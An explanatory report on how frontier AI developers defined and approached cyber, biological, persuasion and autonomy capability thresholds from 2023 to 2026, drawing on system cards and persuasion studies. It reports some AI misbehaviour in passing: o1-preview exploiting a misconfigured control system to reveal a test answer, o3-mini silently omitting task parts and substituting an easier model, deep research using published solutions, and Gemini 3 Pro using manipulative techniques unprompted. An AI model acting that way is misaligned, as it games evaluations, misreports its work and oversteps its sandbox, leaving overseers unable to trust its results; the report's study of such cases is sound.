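# The order in which frontier AI models neared cyber, biological, persuasion and autonomy thresholds, 2023 to 2026

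## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and what counts as nearing one

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, set these levels in advance and test new models against them. They publish each model's results, usually in a system card, a technical document released with the model. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, adopted its first policy on such thresholds in September 2023. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December, and Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, in May 2024.

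The thresholds are deliberately high. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chatbot that helps with a small fraud does harm without coming near any threshold, and companies handle such cases under other rules. The policies that set these thresholds began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own as a voluntary framework. But lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

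### Four domains of harm

In biology and chemistry, developers fear that a model will make up for training that a would-be attacker lacks. The more immediate danger is that it could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It could also help create a new biological or chemical agent that does damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, which is a graver but less immediate danger. Both dangers depend on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools. Even an alarming answer provides no uplift if a textbook or search engine would have worked as well.

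Cyber thresholds concern models that find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks. A shortage of skilled labour limits how many attacks anyone can mount, and OpenAI is concerned that automation would remove that limit and give attackers an advantage over defenders. The most extreme case is a model that finds and exploits zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in many well-defended systems with no person directing it. OpenAI lists military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure among the possible targets.

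Developers agree least about persuasion. Google calls it harmful manipulation, meaning that a model could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes this threshold as exploratory and the research behind it as nascent. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying its harms did not fit the definition of severe harm. Anthropic has no persuasion threshold in its main policy, but it does test whether models can run influence campaigns.

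Autonomy covers two abilities that OpenAI once grouped under a single heading. Autonomous replication is a model's ability to obtain resources and keep copies of itself running without human help. AI research automation, which OpenAI calls AI self-improvement, is the ability to build better AI or greatly speed up that work. The harm is indirect. People might lose the ability to oversee AI systems, or the other dangerous capabilities might develop faster than anyone can prepare for them.

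### Three frameworks, two tiers

OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each domain it tracks. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while a model at Critical creates one with no ready precedent. OpenAI must keep a High model secure during development and have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A Critical model needs working safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what the Critical safeguards would be, and it promised to halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had done so.

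Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. According to GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. ASL-3 combines tighter security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) with filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic first applied it in May 2025.

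In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It kept the name ASL-3 for protections it already has, but stopped drawing up fixed lists of controls for future levels. The current version (2026) lists two sets of measures for each threshold, those Anthropic plans to take itself and those it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic calls them CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel ones. The other two concern the automation of research and AI systems in a position to sabotage important work.

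The policy has no cyber threshold. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it only to partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. A developer can therefore sharply restrict a model because of its cyber abilities without declaring that the model has crossed a threshold.

Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. It defines each one by identifying a path to severe harm and the minimum set of abilities a model would need to complete it. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons share one CCL, cyber and manipulation have one each, and AI research has two. Before a model at a CCL is released publicly, Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level. In April 2026, Google added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not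 severe harm.

These labels correspond only roughly, but closely enough to group into two tiers. The lower tier is each company's first threshold that requires strong safeguards, which is High at OpenAI, ASL-3 or CB-1 at Anthropic, and the first CCL at Google. The upper tier is the next threshold, which is Critical at OpenAI and CB-2 at Anthropic. Google has no upper tier for weapons, cyber or manipulation. The tiers fit AI research least well. Anthropic's current threshold for AI research is met if models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, so it is closer to OpenAI's Critical than to High.

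### Four kinds of statement

A flag is a developer's public statement that a model has reached a threshold, may have reached it, or has set off an early warning for it. Developers phrase flags in four main ways, and the phrasing determines how much the company is claiming and what it has to do next.

The weakest claim is that a model has passed an alert threshold. Google sets this threshold slightly below a CCL so that a model does not pass the CCL unnoticed between two rounds of testing. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google must assess how close the model is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google concludes that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold instead.

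"Cannot rule out" goes further, meaning that the developer's evidence no longer excludes the capability but does not establish it. OpenAI has committed to start work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding, and to protect during development any model it forecasts will reach Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) used the phrase on 7 August, the day after the company reached that conclusion about Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, described work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

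When a developer says it is "treating" a model as having reached a threshold, it has decided to apply that tier's safeguards without settling whether the model belongs there. Developers often do this because they could not rule the capability out, so "cannot rule out" and "treated as" are both precautionary labels. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 for this reason, according to a summary of the company's *System card* (2025).

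"Meets" is the only one of the four terms that means the model has the capability. All of the tier's requirements then apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), dated 3 September, uses the term for GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cyber. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the restrictions that followed, including stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and closer monitoring. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers at first.

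A precautionary flag doesn't reliably date a capability, because it marks when a company could no longer rule the capability out. The capability itself may have arrived later, or it may have arrived earlier and been missed in testing. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a determined user could get a model to do.

Companies also don't strictly separate saying that a model has a capability from saying that they treat it as having one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the company's judgment in its summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". A few pages later, the company calls the question difficult to settle with full confidence and describes earlier models as "conservatively treated" as CB-1. The more guarded wording fits the evidence better, because Anthropic concludes from the tests only that the model may cross the threshold.

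A developer can report signs that a model is nearing a threshold without declaring that the model may have reached it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. It responded by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Anthropic said that the later Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but that this judgment was much less clear than for previous models.

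### How a flag is made

The process starts with automated tests, which require few enough resources to run on every important model. Developers try to measure what an attacker could do with the system, so they often test a version that rarely refuses harmful requests and give it the best tools available. They also decide in advance what score would be concerning. On a set of virology questions that include images, for example, Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22 percent. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent. That score alone did not show whether the model had reached the threshold, because a model that answers questions well may still be unable to help someone complete a long project in which many steps can fail.

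Expert red-teaming measures the danger more directly. Specialists play the attacker, try to develop a harmful plan with the model, and then rate how much it helped. Anthropic's uplift scale runs from zero, where the model adds nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to four, where it supplies rare insights that few experts in the world could offer. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median of two, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields.

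Human uplift trials measure how access to a model changes people's performance on a task. Typically some participants work with the model and others without it, and graders compare the results. These trials are slow and expensive, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Developers also use harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, five teams, each made up of a biologist with a doctorate and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from which teams.

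Company leaders decide whether these results warrant a flag. At OpenAI, staff compile the automated results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, which may involve outside experts and laboratory studies. It then advises on safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to the company's risk assessments. Outside testers supply evidence to both companies but have no vote, so every flag is partly a company's judgment about its own product.

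For example, OpenAI tested the cyber skills of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released on 5 February 2026. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each took three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It matched each skill with a test. One test used professional-level hacking competition problems, another (CVE-Bench) used real flaws in web applications, and the third used a simulated computer network that the model had to attack in several steps. OpenAI set a "canary" threshold for each test, which is a warning score similar to Google's alert thresholds.

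Earlier models had missed at least one of the three marks. GPT-5.2-Codex, the previous version, was not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, although it only matched its predecessor on the competition problems and scored 90 percent against 87 on CVE-Bench. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, partly because the imitation network had no defenders who might notice an intruder and react. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states, "We do not have definitive evidence that this model reaches our High threshold." The company treated the model as High anyway and switched on the corresponding safeguards. The system card also continues to treat the model as High in biology, like the rest of the GPT-5 family, and finds that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

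As the biology rating suggests, once a company flags a model in one domain, it tends to flag later models there too. It usually carries over the safeguards it has already built for that tier and has less reason to argue about whether each new model qualifies, so the first flag in a domain is the most informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the version open to all users still has biology and cyber safeguards.

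### Main flags by date

| Domain | Tier | Flag, or finding short of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Lower | May 2025: Anthropic, Claude Opus 4, cannot rule out; July 2025: OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, treated as |
| Biological and chemical | Upper | 1 September 2026: Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, not crossed |
| Cyber | Lower | Spring 2025: Google, Gemini 2.5, alert threshold passed; 5 February 2026: OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, treated as |
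| Cyber | Upper | 7 August 2026: OpenAI, Astra, cannot rule out; 3 September 2026: OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, meets |
| Persuasion | No shared tiers | 1 September 2026: Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, inconclusive |
| Autonomy (AI research) | Lower | September 2026: OpenAI, below High |
| Autonomy (AI research) | Upper | 1 September 2026: Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1, not crossed |

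## 2023 to early 2025: what was expected first and what the first ratings showed

Before any model came close to a High threshold, OpenAI named four dangers it intended to track in a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomous replication, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published that December, set four risk levels for each danger (Low, Medium, High and Critical). Its sample scorecard put persuasion and autonomy at Medium and the other two at Low, but OpenAI said the entries were purely illustrative, so they are not a forecast.

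OpenAI also worked through two hypothetical cases, one in which a newly trained model reached High in persuasion and one in which staff projected that a model would reach Critical in cyber within six months. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025, before any of its models reached High in that category. The cyber case looks more prescient, given what the company announced about Astra in August 2026.

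Researchers at Google DeepMind started from a similar list. In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues published *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, which describes tests they tried out on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. The tests covered persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (their name for autonomous replication) and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and change its own workings). The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

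Two months later, the company's first safety framework used a different list, with seven critical levels across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and none for persuasion. Google planned to have the framework working by early 2025, which it expected to be "well before these risks materialize". Gemini 2.5 passed Google's alert threshold for cyber soon afterwards, in spring 2025. This was only an alert, so Google's expectation was not strictly wrong.

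Anthropic's original policy said a model could need ASL-3 safeguards because of misuse risk or because of its own autonomy. In a play-money prediction market, *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, traders bet on which would come first, and they put the chance that it would be misuse risk at 90 percent. But that estimate dates from May 2025 or later, and Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, so it is poor evidence of what people expected in 2023.

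The market also shows how hard such questions are to settle. Its creator promised to resolve it as "yes" if Anthropic claimed to have passed its CBRN threshold before its thresholds for AI research or for software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a precaution but made no such claim.

### Biological trials in early 2024

By January 2024, people were already claiming that chatbots could help people make biological weapons. Two studies tested the idea that month, and neither found a clear effect.

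Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran the first at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Teams of experts played malicious non-state groups, and each planned a hypothetical attack within a realistic scenario. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model, according to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). After the researchers compared the plans, RAND concluded that the existing generation of models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack.

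For the other study, *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation*, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, then asked everyone to complete tasks from the stages of making a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

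These results are weaker than they may sound. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND recruited only 15 groups of three people, and argued against treating either of two recent experiments on the subject as conclusive. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the RAND researchers' own caveat that the outcome was sensitive to who was on each team. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad group could hide a modest benefit from the model. The post's author still wanted to publicise the negative result, having earlier helped to spread claims to the contrary.

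Both studies also tested models that were soon out of date. OpenAI ran a similar trial on GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the summer of 2024, again randomly assigning experts and novices to work with or without it. OpenAI still rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats that August, but gave its next model a higher rating five weeks later.

### What Medium meant

OpenAI's Medium rating was one level below High, which put it below the lower tier. Google had no equivalent to Medium. Its lowest biological threshold was for a model that could significantly help non-experts, which is much closer to OpenAI's High. The first Medium ratings therefore cover only OpenAI's models, judged by OpenAI's own definitions.

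| Domain | Medium | High | First model rated Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | About as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | As persuasive as a person who can bring about change across a whole country | GPT-4o, 8 August 2024 |
| CBRN | Meaningfully better help for experts making a known threat | The same help for anyone with basic training, or help for an expert developing a new threat | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 |
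| Autonomy | Reliably chains actions together and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks | Carries out open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a company's real codebase | o3-mini, 31 January 2025 |
| Cyber | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by saving over half their time on key tasks | Develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets alone, or executes a whole operation from a detailed plan | Deep research, 25 February 2025 |

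A Medium rating required little of OpenAI. The company could release any model that scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. Stricter requirements began at High, where OpenAI could not release a model until safeguards had reduced the risk to Medium. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a lot therefore depended on whether a model was rated Medium or High. If OpenAI had rated o1-preview High, it could not have released the model immediately.

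By early 2025 OpenAI had responded to its Medium ratings by filtering some harmful material out of training data, monitoring more closely for misuse in biology and persuasion, and training its models to refuse certain political persuasion tasks. It had also begun work on how a model might steal its own weights or improve itself. Under the framework, the company could have released the same models without taking these steps.

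### Persuasion and biology, August and September 2024

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains the first of the four ratings. OpenAI measured how people's opinions on selected political topics changed after they saw articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o, and compared the effect with the effect of articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the writers overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. Its text "marginally" crossed into Medium under limits OpenAI registered in advance. The company's Safety Advisory Group called the rating borderline.

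OpenAI rated the spoken version of GPT-4o Low for persuasion. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states with uncompetitive Senate races and measured how the model's audio clips and live conversations affected their party preferences, including whether any effect lasted a week. Neither the clips nor the conversations were more persuasive than a human's.

GPT-4o was probably not the first model to write as persuasively as an ordinary person. In September 2024 OpenAI published results from a different test, based on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Human graders scored replies from models and from Reddit users. GPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, was level with the Reddit users, as its replies had a 50 percent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. For GPT-4o the figure was 78 percent. The comparison is only suggestive because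 Reddit comments are not op-eds, but models may have had this ability before it was measured in August 2024.

Biology came next, when OpenAI (2024) rated it Medium in the system card for o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not attribute the change to any single score, but two of its tests most closely match the definition of Medium, which is about helping experts.

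In one test, 44 biologists compared the models' answers on making biological threats with answers that human experts had written using the internet. OpenAI set a high bar by taking the human answers from the three best responses to each question. The biologists preferred the answers of a version of o1-preview without safety training for accuracy 72 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for GPT-4o, so the higher rating reflects a real difference between the models and not just a change in measurement. In the other test, six biologists used o1-preview for a week to answer similar questions. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, although it often invented citations and was weak on the details of very long laboratory procedures.

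Other results barely improved. o1-preview scored 69 percent and GPT-4o 67 percent on multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. Both scored only 39 percent on questions about planning a molecular cloning experiment. Models also failed most tasks that required them to operate biological software or order supplies on their own.

OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but could not enable non-experts to make one, because that takes hands-on laboratory skills. The LessWrong critique questioned the claim about non-experts. OpenAI released the model while it was still developing a laboratory test that would have examined those skills directly. The evidence that o1-preview had reached Medium was therefore better than the evidence that it fell short of High. OpenAI also rated the full version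 of o1 Medium that December.

### Autonomy and cyber, January and February 2025

In 2023, testers had already examined whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, but OpenAI first raised its autonomy rating because of a model's programming ability. The o3-mini system card (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the change to performance on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems checked by human reviewers. The model receives code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix without seeing the tests used to check it. o3-mini fixed 61 percent of the 477 problems that OpenAI used.

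That score depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI had given o3-mini new internal tools for editing and debugging files. With the older setup that OpenAI used for its other models, o3-mini scored 39 percent, below o1's 48 percent. o1 would quite possibly have reached Medium too if OpenAI had tested it with the better tools.

A model could be rated Medium for autonomy in two ways, and o3-mini qualified only through its coding ability. When OpenAI tested it on tasks related to acquiring resources, such as setting up another AI model on a server, it sometimes passed the automatic grader. Staff who read those attempts found that it had left out major parts of the work without saying so, for instance by substituting an easier model for the one requested. On a test that asked it to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's own engineers, o3-mini scored zero. OpenAI suspected that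 the model was confused about how to use its tools, so the score is weak evidence about its research ability. The rating is best read as a sign of good programming, with little bearing on whether o3-mini could survive on its own.

Cyber was last. OpenAI relied on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It sorted the challenges by whether they required high-school, university or professional skills. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported a large jump in scores for deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports. The feature ran on an early version of the model o3.

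| Model | High school | University | Professional | Cyber rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | Low |
| o1-preview (near-final version) | 27% | 0% | 3% | Low |
| o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Low |
| Deep research, without web access | 82% | 55% | 47% | Medium |

These are success rates over repeated attempts, ten per challenge for GPT-4o and twelve for the others. OpenAI revised a small share of the challenges along the way, so minor differences mean little. The gap between o3-mini and deep research is far too wide for those revisions to explain.

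Deep research did even better with web access, solving 70 percent of the professional challenges. Some of these successes were effectively cheating, because the model had found published solutions online. OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or answers. Its success rate per attempt on professional challenges then fell from 30 percent to 18 percent, and web access no longer made a significant difference. The Medium rating still holds, because deep research also met OpenAI's threshold for Medium without web access.

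More seriously, the challenges may not measure what the definition describes. A Medium rating was supposed to mean that a model makes skilled attackers much more productive, but OpenAI inferred this from the challenges and did not time any attackers at work. It acknowledged that the challenges are unlike real operations. Competitors know that a weakness exists, receive a hint about where to start, and face no defenders, whereas a real attacker has to link several weaknesses and avoid detection.

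The puzzles could also miss signs of skill. During the o1-preview tests, a fault in OpenAI's equipment kept one challenge from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system on the computer running the test, and used it to restart the challenge in a way that displayed the answer. OpenAI regarded this as harmless troubleshooting but also saw elements of power-seeking in it. The model's cyber rating remained Low.

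### How much the order reveals

All four ratings came within 201 days. The last two, autonomy and cyber, were 25 days apart, and their order depended on OpenAI's release schedule. Deep research scored 68 percent on SWE-bench Verified and was rated Medium for both autonomy and cyber, so if OpenAI had released it before o3-mini, both ratings would have appeared on the same day. The gap between persuasion and cyber is harder to explain by timing, because GPT-4o, o1-preview and o3-mini were all rated Medium for persuasion but Low for cyber.

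Persuasion reached Medium early because of how the thresholds were defined as well as what the models could do. To reach Medium in persuasion, a model had to write about as convincingly as an ordinary columnist, which is a common skill, while in cyber it had to speed up professionals whose skills are scarce. The biology threshold fell in between, since the model had to be useful to existing experts.

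The categories also did not approach High in the order they had reached Medium. In February 2025, just as cyber reached Medium, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the High threshold soon. It was also rethinking how to measure persuasion. No further Medium ratings followed, because the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025 dropped that level. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first to use the new framework.

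## Persuasion, 2024 to 2026: rated early, then treated differently by each developer

OpenAI's persuasion rating stayed at Medium from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and in April 2025 the company stopped tracking the category. Google, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold that September.

The Medium rating came early partly because a model only had to match ordinary writers. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI compared such a model to a very large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce that could help with scams, marketing or political campaigns. The next level, High, required the influence of a national figure, so a model could improve a lot and still be rated Medium. At Critical, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

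Opinion change is also easy to measure. Researchers can recruit thousands of people online, ask for their views on an issue, let them talk to a chatbot for a few minutes and then ask again. A comparable trial in biology needs a laboratory, and nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot can make a biological weapon.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

OpenAI's first persuasion tests used real people. In the voice study of GPT-4o, the model's audio clips had 78 percent of the persuasive effect of clips recorded by a human, and its conversations had 65 percent of the effect of talking to a person. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effects had almost vanished.

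Later tests moved further from measuring changes of mind. The main evidence in OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* (2025) is the Reddit test that OpenAI had used in September 2024. Graders rated how persuasive each reply seemed, and the people who had posted the original opinions never saw the models' arguments. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles of human replies. OpenAI found no clear sign of superhuman performance, which it put well above the 95th percentile, and concluded that o3-mini did not outperform top human writers.

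The persuasion tests published for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 had no human participants. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (2025) describes two games in which the model tried to manipulate GPT-4o. In one, it played a con artist asking for part of an imaginary $100 and obtained a payment in 57 percent of conversations. It often asked for only two or three dollars, so OpenAI's deep research model, which succeeded less often, took more money overall. In the other game, GPT-4.5 had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word without arousing suspicion, and it won 72 percent of the time.

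Neither game could show whether a model had the influence of a national political figure. OpenAI acknowledged that real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalise content, spread it and present it over time. The influence operations it had caught often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which a single conversation does not capture.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

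The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has five criteria for a danger it will track:

- There is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure how close models are to causing that harm.
- The harm would meet OpenAI's definition of severe.
- Nobody could have caused it on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

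OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria, but did not say which of the five it failed. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content. It also left persuasion off its list of dangers that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve more research. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune that the company would stop assessing models for this risk before release, and would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and watch for violations.

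The fifth criterion probably gives the easiest grounds for excluding persuasion, since propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this reasoning fails for a sufficiently persuasive model. People the model had convinced might not want to undo the damage, and it could convince them that it was not dangerous. Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI and society could handle Medium-level persuasion by other means. His objection is stronger for High and Critical models, because a company that waits for such a model before testing for one may be too late.

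Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models approached them. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. But an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought the terms of service were a reasonable place to deal with persuasion. The researcher said it was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

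OpenAI's results do not show that any of its models was close to High when it ended the ratings, but the tests were poorly suited to detecting that level of influence, so the results do not convincingly rule it out. Ending the ratings also made it much harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI's later models came closer.

### Google adds a threshold

In September 2025, Google announced that it was adding a critical level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). Google defines the danger by its consequences, whereas OpenAI had compared models with human persuaders. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had built a new set of tests that included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

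Google DeepMind published results from those tests two months later in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the study, 610 people recruited online in Britain either talked to a chatbot or read flashcards of common arguments about the same topic. The researchers told the chatbot to push a particular position and gave it manipulative techniques it could use. They measured changes in opinion and two behaviours, signing a petition and agreeing to donate to a cause.

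On most measures, both Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro changed people's minds and behaviour more than the flashcards did. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came near Google's alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even when not told to persuade, but the researchers found no evidence that this made it more effective. A study of this size could miss a modest improvement, and flashcards are a weak baseline, but Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level.

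In March 2026, Google also reported a larger body of work in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), covering nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In some studies, a model tried to influence simulated investments, and in others it tried to change which dietary supplements people preferred. Models were least effective on health, and success in one field did not predict success in another. This makes a single persuasion score hard to interpret, because a model might be good at influencing investments but poor at changing supplement preferences.

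Google kept manipulation among its misuse thresholds when it revised the framework in April 2026. The Gemini 3 Pro result predates Gemini 4, so it does not show how close the newer model is to the threshold.

Anthropic has no formal persuasion threshold, so no result in its tests of influence campaigns automatically triggers stronger safeguards. Its September 2026 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 was inconclusive. As of December 2026, no developer is known to have declared that a model has reached a persuasion threshold tied to severe harm.

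### What independent experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. The research team included members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

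The most persuasive standard model was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 11.8 points, followed by GPT-4.5 at 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 at 9.1. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive when it talked to people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. The effect also lasted better than in OpenAI's voice study, with between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remaining a month later.

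Hackenburg and colleagues then studied what made models more persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power helped, but changing its later training or its instructions could help more. One method used a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing, then sent that reply. It made a small open model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Personalising arguments, a common fear about AI propaganda, added less than half a point on average.

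| Change | Extra opinion change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points | Larger models were more accurate when later training was identical |
| Choosing the reply predicted to be most persuasive (open models) | 2.3 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | For GPT-4o of March 2025, accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% |
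| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points | Share of accurate claims fell by 12.5 points |

The loss of accuracy seems to come from how much the models say. They were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the versions that made the most claims also got more of them wrong. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its accuracy fell but it did not become significantly more persuasive. They estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

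*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature the same day, describes a smaller experiment on an actual election choice. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

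*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) directly compared chatbots with methods that campaigns already use, which the studies above did not. It reported two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven newer models. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. Chatbots also had a larger effect on the minimum wage, 13.6 points against 5.9, but the researchers adapted the human figure from an earlier study because a technical fault had blanked out the video. That study had found no significant difference between campaign messages from people and from an older Claude model.

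The comparison favours the chatbots on length, since the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. Chen and colleagues measured opinions only immediately afterwards. They counted people who switched to supporting or opposing a policy, so their figures are not comparable with the points on Hackenburg's scale.

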